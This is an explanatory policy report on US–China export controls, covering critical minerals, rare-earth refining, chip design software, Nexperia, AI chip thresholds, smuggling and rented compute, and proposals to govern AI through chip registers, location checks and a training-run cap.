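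### Gallium and germanium

In August 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. Gallium is used in lasers and in power and radio chips, and germanium is used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. In December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its controls on chip technology, Beijing banned sales of both metals to the United States.

Gallium now costs about nine times as much in Europe as it did before the licences. The table takes its earlier prices from Fastmarkets' *China grants gallium, germanium export licences; hafnium prices stable; indium fundamentals weak* and its later ones from Argus' *European Ga, Ge prices surge on supply squeeze* (2025) and a 2026 Argus price list.

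| Date | Gallium price in Europe, per kg |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023, before the licences | $250–265 |
| 4 October 2023 | $400–450 |
| Start of 2025 (implied by Argus) | about $575 |
| 24 July 2025 | $850–900 |
| 12 May 2026 | $2,300–2,500 |

Stockpiling is a likelier cause of the latest rise in gallium prices than the Gulf war, since makers of gallium chips said they were building up reserves. Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double* (2026) attributes part of the rise to the war, which shut aluminium smelters in Qatar and Bahrain. That is doubtful, because gallium comes from alumina refineries, not smelters, and neither country produces gallium.

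Schnebele (2026) estimates in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary, that US gallium imports rose from 11,000 kg in 2024 to 25,000 kg in 2025, even though the ban lasted until November. Producers outside China made only about 9,000 kg of new gallium in 2025, so much of the imported gallium must have been recycled, held in stock or resold by a third country. Market participants told Argus that gallium had also been smuggled, and that Beijing had responded by making exporters wait more than three months for a licence.

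American buyers still had reason to worry because their reported stocks at the end of 2025 were about 3,400 kg, enough for roughly nine weeks of use.

The ban had more effect on germanium. Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026) estimates that US imports of the metal fell 67% in 2025. Imports of germanium dioxide rose, mostly from Belgium and Canada, so total germanium imports fell by only about a quarter. The average European price of the metal tripled between 2023 and 2025. By August 2025 germanium cost over $4,000 per kilogram in the United States and about $2,000 in China, according to Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce* (2025). Anyone who smuggled it from China to the United States could therefore sell it for about twice what they paid.

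### Why refining matters more than ore

Ore for these metals is not especially scarce outside China. According to Schnebele, idle gallium plants in Europe and Asia could together produce an estimated 100,000 kg a year, about five times American consumption.

Two planned projects could add to that. The Greek company Metlen intends to make up to 50 tonnes a year from 2028, and Rio Tinto and Indium Corporation hope to reach 40 tonnes a year in Canada. Together they would make about two and a half times what China was exporting in early 2025. But China has 700 tonnes a year of unused capacity, enough to undercut the new producers if Beijing allowed the exports. Exports are only about 4% of China's gallium output, so China loses little by withholding them.

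Rare earths are harder to replace because they are much harder to refine. They are a group of 17 metals that occur mixed together and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Refiners dissolve the ore in acid and mix it with a solvent that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour. One pass barely changes the mixture, so they repeat it many times. If each pass multiplies the ratio between two metals by $\beta$, separating them to a purity of $P$ takes at least

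$$n = \frac{2\,\ln\!\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)}{\ln \beta}$$

passes. For neodymium and praseodymium, which go into strong magnets, $\beta$ is around 1.5, so a purity of 99.9% takes at least 34 passes. Real plants need more than this minimum and have to repeat the process for other pairs of metals, so a refinery may have hundreds of tanks. It also has to dispose of acid and often of radioactive waste.

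China dominates rare-earth processing because it has spent decades building these plants and training people to run them. Since 2023 it has also banned exports of the separation technology. The United States has a large rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass in California, but until April 2025 its owner sold much of the output to China for refining. A new mine would do little for American buyers unless someone also built a refinery outside China.

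### April to July 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot. China also barred 16 American organisations from receiving dual-use goods, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

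The rare-earth licence requirement applied to buyers in every country. Officials approved few applications at first, and by May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford shut a plant in Chicago for a week that month because it could not get enough magnets, so its stockpile had lasted less than two months.

American and Chinese negotiators agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut tariffs, and Washington expected China's rare-earth export licences to follow. When these were slow to arrive, the US Commerce Department told the three main sellers of chip-design software that they now needed licences to sell to China. Siemens' letter was dated 23 May (Ma and Zhong, 2025, *US lifts chip design export curbs on China*), and Synopsys received one on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025).

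Talks in London in June did not immediately end the restrictions. The department withdrew them on 2 July, 40 days after the date of Siemens' letter.

### Why chip designers can't easily switch software

A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand. Engineers describe in code what the chip should do, and design software chooses the circuits, arranges them and routes the wires between them. Other programs then check that signals arrive on time and that the foundry can manufacture the layout.

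Foundries make chip design software difficult to replace. A foundry gives designers files that describe its manufacturing process, and it tests specific vendors' programs with each new generation of that process. A designer who uses an untested program may not discover a mistake until the chips come back months later, after paying for an expensive set of masks.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold more than 70% of the Chinese market for chip design software, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Chinese programs are much less versatile, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* (2025).

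Cutting off access to design software takes time to do damage, because customers can generally keep running what they have installed until their licences expire, though they lose updates and technical support. A chip takes a year or more to design, so 40 days without support would have delayed most projects by weeks at worst. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how Chinese designers would cope with a ban lasting several years.

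The cut-off ended quickly mainly because it was meant to speed up rare earth shipments from China. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes it as a response to Beijing's delays and argues that a ban so disruptive looked more like a negotiating tactic than a lasting policy. The ban also hurt American companies. Synopsys earned about 16% of its revenue in China in its 2024 financial year, and a longer ban could have strengthened its Chinese rivals, a risk ASML also warns about for its own business.

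China could also have held out longer. American carmakers had weeks' worth of magnets, while Chinese chip designers could probably have worked for months with the software they had. Washington lifted the software ban in return for faster export licences, but China kept its licensing system.

### The October rules and the truce

The fight resumed on 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business in which they own at least a half share. The change, known as the Affiliates Rule, covered thousands more subsidiaries at once.

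China answered on 9 October with its broadest rare-earth controls so far. They added five metals and covered some goods made outside China, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A foreign magnet maker would have needed Beijing's permission to export a $10,000 shipment containing $10 worth of Chinese rare earths. The controls also required case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential.

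The rules resembled American claims over foreign products, but their threshold was far below the traditional 25%. Nobody knows whether China could have enforced them, because the rules on foreign goods were not due to take full effect until 1 December. Many companies would probably have complied anyway, since Beijing could have cut off their supplies if they refused.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, where the two sides discussed AI chips. Each government then suspended its autumn measures for a year from 10 November. China also suspended for a year its ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States.

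The truce has barely held since then. On 9 November 2026 both governments extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) covers the American extension, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) covers the Chinese one. China later extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

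Both sides kept using trade measures in the meantime. China listed ten more American companies for restrictions in June 2026. In late November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which often cost a few cents each. A car contains hundreds of them. The company is based in Nijmegen and makes much of its silicon in Germany and Britain. But before the dispute over control of the company, about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Nexperia's owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States put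 on its export blacklist in December 2024.

On 30 September 2025, a day after Washington announced the Affiliates Rule, the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods. This let him block or reverse decisions at Nexperia for a year but did not transfer ownership. He said poor management put the company's technology and production at risk of being moved out of Europe.

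The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but court documents later showed that American officials had told it in June that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, would almost certainly have to be replaced for the company to get an exemption. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended him and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside control.

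On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese factory and its subcontractors from exporting. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, though no AI developer reported a delay. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada, and European manufacturers warned that they could be next. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test a replacement part before using it.

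The Chinese and Dutch governments settled their part of the dispute quickly. After the Busan meeting, China began to allow exports for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order he had issued 50 days earlier.

The company did not recover as quickly. Nexperia had stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan in late October, saying that the local managers had not paid. The Chinese plant could export chips again, but it lacked the wafers to make them and began looking for Chinese ones. By September 2026 it had resumed operations and gradually rebuilt its supply chain, according to Yicai's interview with the head of Nexperia's Chinese business.

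The rest of the dispute is still in court. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026) reports that a Dongguan court froze assets worth about $300 million, and that Wingtech is seeking more than $1 billion in damages. In November, Nexperia began a $2 billion claim against Wingtech, its founder and two Chinese units, accusing them of building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the allegations.

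Later that month the Amsterdam court imposed further restrictions on Wingtech. The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake. They deny planning to break up the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese business, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

Both sides have therefore lost leverage. Nexperia's Dutch half can no longer control the Chinese plant by withholding wafers, and China will have less power over European carmakers as they approve other suppliers.

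### Which controls lasted

The table shows what happened to the main controls.

| Control | Start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China | October 2022 | In force, tightened in November 2026 |
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium, all countries | August 2023 | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
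| Chinese ban on gallium and germanium sales to the US | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths, all countries | April 2025 | In force |
| US licences for design software | May 2025 | Withdrawn in July 2025 |
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rules on five more rare earths and foreign goods | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

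The four controls that governments withdrew or suspended all date from December 2024 or later, and mostly served as retaliation or bargaining chips. They support the view that governments soon match each other's leverage and bargain it away. The Affiliates Rule is a partial exception because it was meant to close a loophole in existing American controls, but Washington gave it up too.

The controls still in force have longer-term purposes. Washington limits advanced chips to slow China's progress, so it has little reason to trade those controls for a concession on something else. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022. The latest expansion took effect on 19 November 2026, ten days after the two governments extended their truce.

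China's general licences have lasted for a different reason: they let Beijing make concessions without repealing its export controls. It can approve more licences when relations improve and fewer when they worsen. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted by Alaska Native News, described the latest extension as "not an elimination of China's export-control regime". Licence applications can also show officials who buys the metals and what they use them for, the same power to observe that Farrell and Newman described in payment networks.

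Retaliation was not automatic either. The Netherlands began refusing China EUV machines in 2019, and China had no comparable reply for four years. It controlled most of the world's gallium and rare earths, but it passed its main export control law only in 2020 and needed time to build a licensing system. A country without a chokepoint might never be able to reply. Japan had several, including its chip materials, but could not get China's tungsten restrictions lifted in 2026. China also halted gallium and germanium sales to Japan that year. It resumed gallium shipments in May but had not resumed germanium by late June, according to Asian Metal's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after four-month hiatus* (2026).

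Even suspended controls affect buyers, who cannot count on supplies after January. Makers of gallium chips have stopped relying on just-in-time deliveries and are building stocks and approving more suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. This raises prices now but would let the companies survive another ban for longer, making the same threat less effective.

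## Export controls on AI chips

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, though it traded away several of its newer controls in 2025. It can restrict access because Nvidia designs most of those chips and TSMC makes them with American tools. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% as much compute as the world's largest. Yet the best Chinese model was only about three months behind the best American ones. Whether people think the controls work tends to depend on which of these gaps they look at.

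### How the limit works

American officials decide which chips are too powerful to sell freely with a score called total processing performance (TPP):

$$\mathrm{TPP} = T \times b$$

A chip's score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Officials would normally refuse the licence. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832. The older A100 scored 4,992, just above the threshold.

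The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to chips made abroad with American technology. A rule covering only goods leaving the United States would have achieved little, because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Every leading foundry uses some American technology, including machines from companies such as Applied Materials. TSMC would therefore also need a licence to make a powerful processor that a Chinese company had designed itself.

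### Four years of changes

Nvidia responded to each limit by designing a chip that fell just under it, and officials then changed the limit.

| Date | American rule | Nvidia's main AI chips open to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for fast chips with fast links | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Links no longer count, but density does | H20 |
| December 2024 | Licence for HBM sold separately | H20 |
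| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | None |
| July 2025 | Officials agree to license the H20 | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | H20 and H200 |
| November 2026 | Licence for data centres abroad that serve Chinese firms | H200, in principle |

The 2023 rule added a measure called performance density (TPP divided by chip area) so that buyers could not get around the limit by joining many small chips. The H20's TPP was 2,368, just under a new threshold of 2,400. But the H20 was better for running AI systems than its TPP suggested, because it had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than TPP when a model is answering users.

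The December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory targeted Chinese chip designers rather than Nvidia. Huawei could get processors from SMIC but needed memory from South Korea to go with them.

The reversals of 2025 had more to do with trade than with chips, and Washington traded at least one limit on AI chips for rare earths. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the April ban on H20 sales to China. The government reversed the ban in July. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said sales had to resume to restart China's shipments of critical materials.

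In December 2025, after the truce with Beijing, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States, where the government could collect the money as a tariff. The January rule covered chips scoring below 21,000, just above the roughly 20,900 of AMD's competing MI325X.

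As of December 2026, officials still refuse licences for anything faster by default. To reduce the risk that chips end up in China, the November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule formally repeals most of a January 2025 rule that would have set up a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

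### Selling chips during a shortage

An H200 that goes to China uses memory and packaging that could have gone into a chip for someone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to deal with this in its January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which required sellers to certify that their exports would not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from American customers. The rule also capped sales to China at half the number sold in the United States.

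The condition on production mentions foundry capacity, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the scarcer input in 2026. The promise not to delay American orders should cover memory too, although compliance is hard to check when the whole industry has a waiting list.

In practice, Beijing limited the trade more than Washington did. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October and then stopped. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, so those chips would provide about seven times as much compute as Huawei's flagship data centre. Their memory would also be enough for about 300,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which could have been used elsewhere.

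### The compute gap

The flagship is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. No outsider has counted its chips, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the number from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs, since almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them appeared to be running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

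*Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C processors and 8,000 of the older 910B. Measured by peak speed, a 910C is equivalent to 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, and the whole site to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has now.

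Comparing single sites can mislead because China might spread its chips over more of them, but the gap in national totals is also large. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910B chips by the end of March 2026. If a 910B is half as fast as a 910C, which joins two similar processor dies, these chips total about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.1 million at Colossus 2 alone.

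Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, the real difference is probably larger than a comparison of peak speeds would show, because Chinese chips come with unreliable and poorly documented software.

China's main shortage is of chips, not buildings or power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 GW of data centres in China and 56 GW in the United States. In September Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

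### Why the models are closer than the chips

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka compared the benchmark scores of closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

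Three months is much less than the compute gap would suggest. Suppose the leader trains its model with $c$ times as much effective compute as the follower, and effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor $G$ each year. The follower is then behind by

$$d = \frac{\ln c}{\ln G}$$

years. If training compute grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.1-fold, $G$ is about 10. A 25-fold gap would put China nearly 17 months behind. A three-month lag corresponds to a gap of only about 1.8.

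Most of the difference probably comes from how each side uses its chips. American companies spread their compute over several competing developers, thousands of experiments and hundreds of millions of users. A Chinese developer can put a large part of a smaller stock into one training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument in advance, predicting that Chinese models would match American ones that year and that the American advantage in total compute would instead affect how widely the economy could use AI.

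Chinese developers also trained on American chips and learned from American models. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia compute from data centres outside China, and this compute was vital to training Kimi K3. Chinese developers also used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This saves much of the compute that the original developer used to find out what works.

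Necessity also pushed Chinese companies to adapt. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers rewrote low-level code to make up for the slow links between those chips. SemiAnalysis describes similar adaptations in how Chinese companies serve their users.

Benchmarks are also an incomplete measure because they compare what models can do, but not how many copies their owners have the compute to run. The number of copies matters more as AI systems take over AI research, and a developer with 25 times the compute can run many more.

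### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate rests largely on reported cases and market evidence. If the median is right and most of the chips were H100s, smugglers delivered more compute in one year than Horinger has now. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that the trade was worth at least $1 billion in the three months after the H20 ban.

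Prosecutors have proved much less smuggling than the estimates suggest. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. At $30,000 per chip, $160 million is about 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the median estimate for 2024. Either the authorities catch a small fraction of the trade or the estimate is too high, and public evidence doesn't show which.

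Nvidia long played down chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell servers to others, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the chips leaked from "our customers' customers' customer".

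According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia tried to check one buyer, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, so inspectors have to open the boxes. Megaspeed would not let Nvidia look inside every box, and Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list.

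Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and that Nvidia itself had obeyed the law. The Justice Department is still investigating. Huang is not a neutral witness, since he had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. But his admission that smuggling happens is somewhat credible because it goes against his company's interest.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import into China, because the controls restricted where chips could be sent but not who could use them over the internet. According to Parekh, renting became the more popular route after the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year earlier.

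The new rule requires a licence when a data centre gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP of compute in total. That is about 760 H100s, while a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies across data centres that work together as one system, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between them. Existing data centres have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

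The rule had already led Moonshot to drop a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia before that deadline. But the licence requirement depends on the exporter knowing who the user is, and Parekh lists leasing through proxies as one of the routes still open.

### Old memory and TSMC's dies

Huawei's chips have depended on two leaks that it may not be able to repeat. One involved dies made by TSMC, which TechInsights found inside one of Huawei's Ascend processors in 2024. TSMC had been making matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying them. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies this way. The Ascend chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 contain about 2.4 million dies, so TSMC may have made most of them. The United States has since required foundries to presume that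 a large, advanced chip is for AI unless its designer can show otherwise, and the November rule left designers fewer ways to do so.

Huawei also stocked up on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 limits. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. A 910C uses eight stacks and a 910B uses four, so the chips sold by March would have used up nearly 10 million of them. Unless Huawei has found more, it will soon depend on Chinese memory makers, which are only starting to produce HBM.

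Epoch AI's figures show what that would mean. Let $h$ be Nvidia's lead in usable HBM, $r$ its lead in compute per gigabyte of memory, and $s$ the amount of HBM that Huawei smuggles, as a multiple of what it gets at home. Huawei's compute output as a fraction of Nvidia's is then

$$\frac{1+s}{h\,r}$$

For 2028, Epoch AI puts $h$ at 11 and $r$ at 9, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would still reach only 11%. The same calculation for 2026 gives about 0.5%, while a 25-fold gap between the companies implies 4%. The two figures probably differ because Huawei is still building chips with memory from its stockpile. The gap could therefore grow after 2026 even as Chinese memory output rises.

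### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the controls can point out that China has money, engineers, electricity and government backing, and still can't get enough chips. DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei processors delayed its next model, according to SemiAnalysis. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The council's claim that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's is too strong. On Epoch AI's numbers, that rise would take Huawei to four times Nvidia's 2026 output, so Nvidia's output would have to grow more than eightfold in a year for the claim to hold.

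The best argument against the controls is that, although they hurt Chinese developers, the United States gains too little from them. If Chinese models stay three months behind, the United States has given up one of the world's largest chip markets for a short lead, and has pushed Chinese developers to write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Huang told an interviewer in April that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). He has a commercial interest in selling the chips, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. A government that wants lasting leverage over Chinese AI might prefer that China keep buying American chips, whose supply it could cut off in a crisis.

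But Beijing may not allow such dependence. It blocked most H200 imports in 2026 while Chinese companies were short of compute, and it wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. Allowing sales would also give China more compute immediately, while any future U.S. leverage is uncertain.

The two sides expect different outcomes in 2027, so events could settle part of the dispute. If compute is holding Chinese developers back, the model gap should widen once they can no longer rent chips. DeepSeek researchers have estimated that the gap could grow from the present three to six months to nine, but their estimate concerned distillation, which Anthropic and OpenAI began to police much more aggressively in September. Because Chinese developers would be losing access to rented chips as distillation is restricted, a wider gap would not by itself show that the chip controls had worked.

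Comparing Chinese developers with each other would be a better test. Losing distillation should hurt them all, but losing rented chips should hurt Moonshot far more than companies with large stocks of Nvidia processors in China. If Moonshot keeps pace with those companies through 2027 without finding another source of chips, the case for the controls will be weaker. Huawei's output also matters. If Chinese HBM production grows much faster than Epoch AI expects, the controls will have gained a few years but produced a stronger competitor.

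## Proposals to govern AI through the chip supply chain

Export controls restrict who may buy AI chips and the machines that make them. Some researchers and lawmakers also want to use these chokepoints to find out who is training large models, trace smuggled chips, or stop anyone from training a model above a certain size. Each plan needs particular suppliers to cooperate for years.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

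*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for governing AI through chips. Its 19 authors include researchers at OpenAI and several universities. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, but compute comes from physical machines.

Large concentrations of compute are detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a great deal of power. Compute is also excludable, since a government can keep a processor away from someone but cannot recall a published algorithm. A few suppliers control the main steps in making it. Finally, it is quantifiable. The number of operations in a training run is

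$$O = N\,s\,u\,t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ the operations each can do per second, $u$ the fraction of that speed they achieve and $t$ the time in seconds. A thousand of Nvidia's H100s, running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, do about $10^{24}$ operations in 12 days.

Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who can build advanced AI, to direct compute towards some uses and away from others, and to enforce rules. They disagree among themselves about which policies are desirable. Monitoring could expose trade secrets, and a government that controlled access to compute could abuse that power, so they recommend leaving consumer hardware and small clusters out of such controls.

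Rules based on compute also miss some dangerous systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A model trained with similarly little compute could help design a pathogen without crossing any threshold meant for chatbots.

### A register of chips and data centres

Under a chip register, makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip. Auditors could then compare the records with the chips they find in data centres. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to forge. One idea is to use the tiny manufacturing differences that make every chip unique, but Sastry and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this cheaply.

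A register records who has the chips but not how they use them. Cloud companies would therefore also have to report customers who rent very large amounts of compute. The United States tried part of this in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report computing clusters above $10^{20}$ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

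The essential supplier is TSMC, but shipment figures from the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could be used to check its reports. If they shipped 8 million stacks for a processor that uses eight, there should be about a million processors. A register showing only 900,000 would mean that about 100,000 processors were missing from it or that somebody was storing the memory.

### Location checks built into chips

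A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time $t$, the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

away, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur, could never answer a server there in less than 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up.

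Location checks fail if somebody extracts a chip's key and copies it to another device. They also can't locate a chip that is switched off, so an unopened server in an approved warehouse looks the same as a smuggled one. Nor do they reveal who is renting a chip, and renting is how many Chinese developers have obtained compute.

Location checks mainly need the cooperation of Nvidia and other American chip designers, so Congress could impose them without a foreign government's consent. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security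 Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) said the Senate's annual defence bill was expected to include the measure, along with the MATCH Act on lithography machines. Senators were still considering the defence bill in mid-November, and the final text was due in December. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), the Senate has separately passed a bill that would reward people who report chip smuggling, but the House must also approve it.

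The industry has questioned whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has nothing in writing to confirm what he was told.

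The bill may not lead to built-in checks. Rehman (2026), who quotes the committee's text but claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead. Owners could easily evade these if they knew when the inspectors were coming. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The text applies to chips when they are exported or transferred, so it probably wouldn't apply to chips already installed abroad until they moved.

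Supporters argue that better tracking of chips would allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says that officials must now choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and exports that smugglers can divert. Location checks would make that choice easier for sales to countries like Malaysia. They would not settle whether to sell to China itself, because chips sold there would be in their declared location.

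### A limit on the size of training runs

The most ambitious proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This research group thinks AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

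MIRI's draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, less than the $3 \times 10^{24}$ that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site, and governments would register all such groups within 120 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

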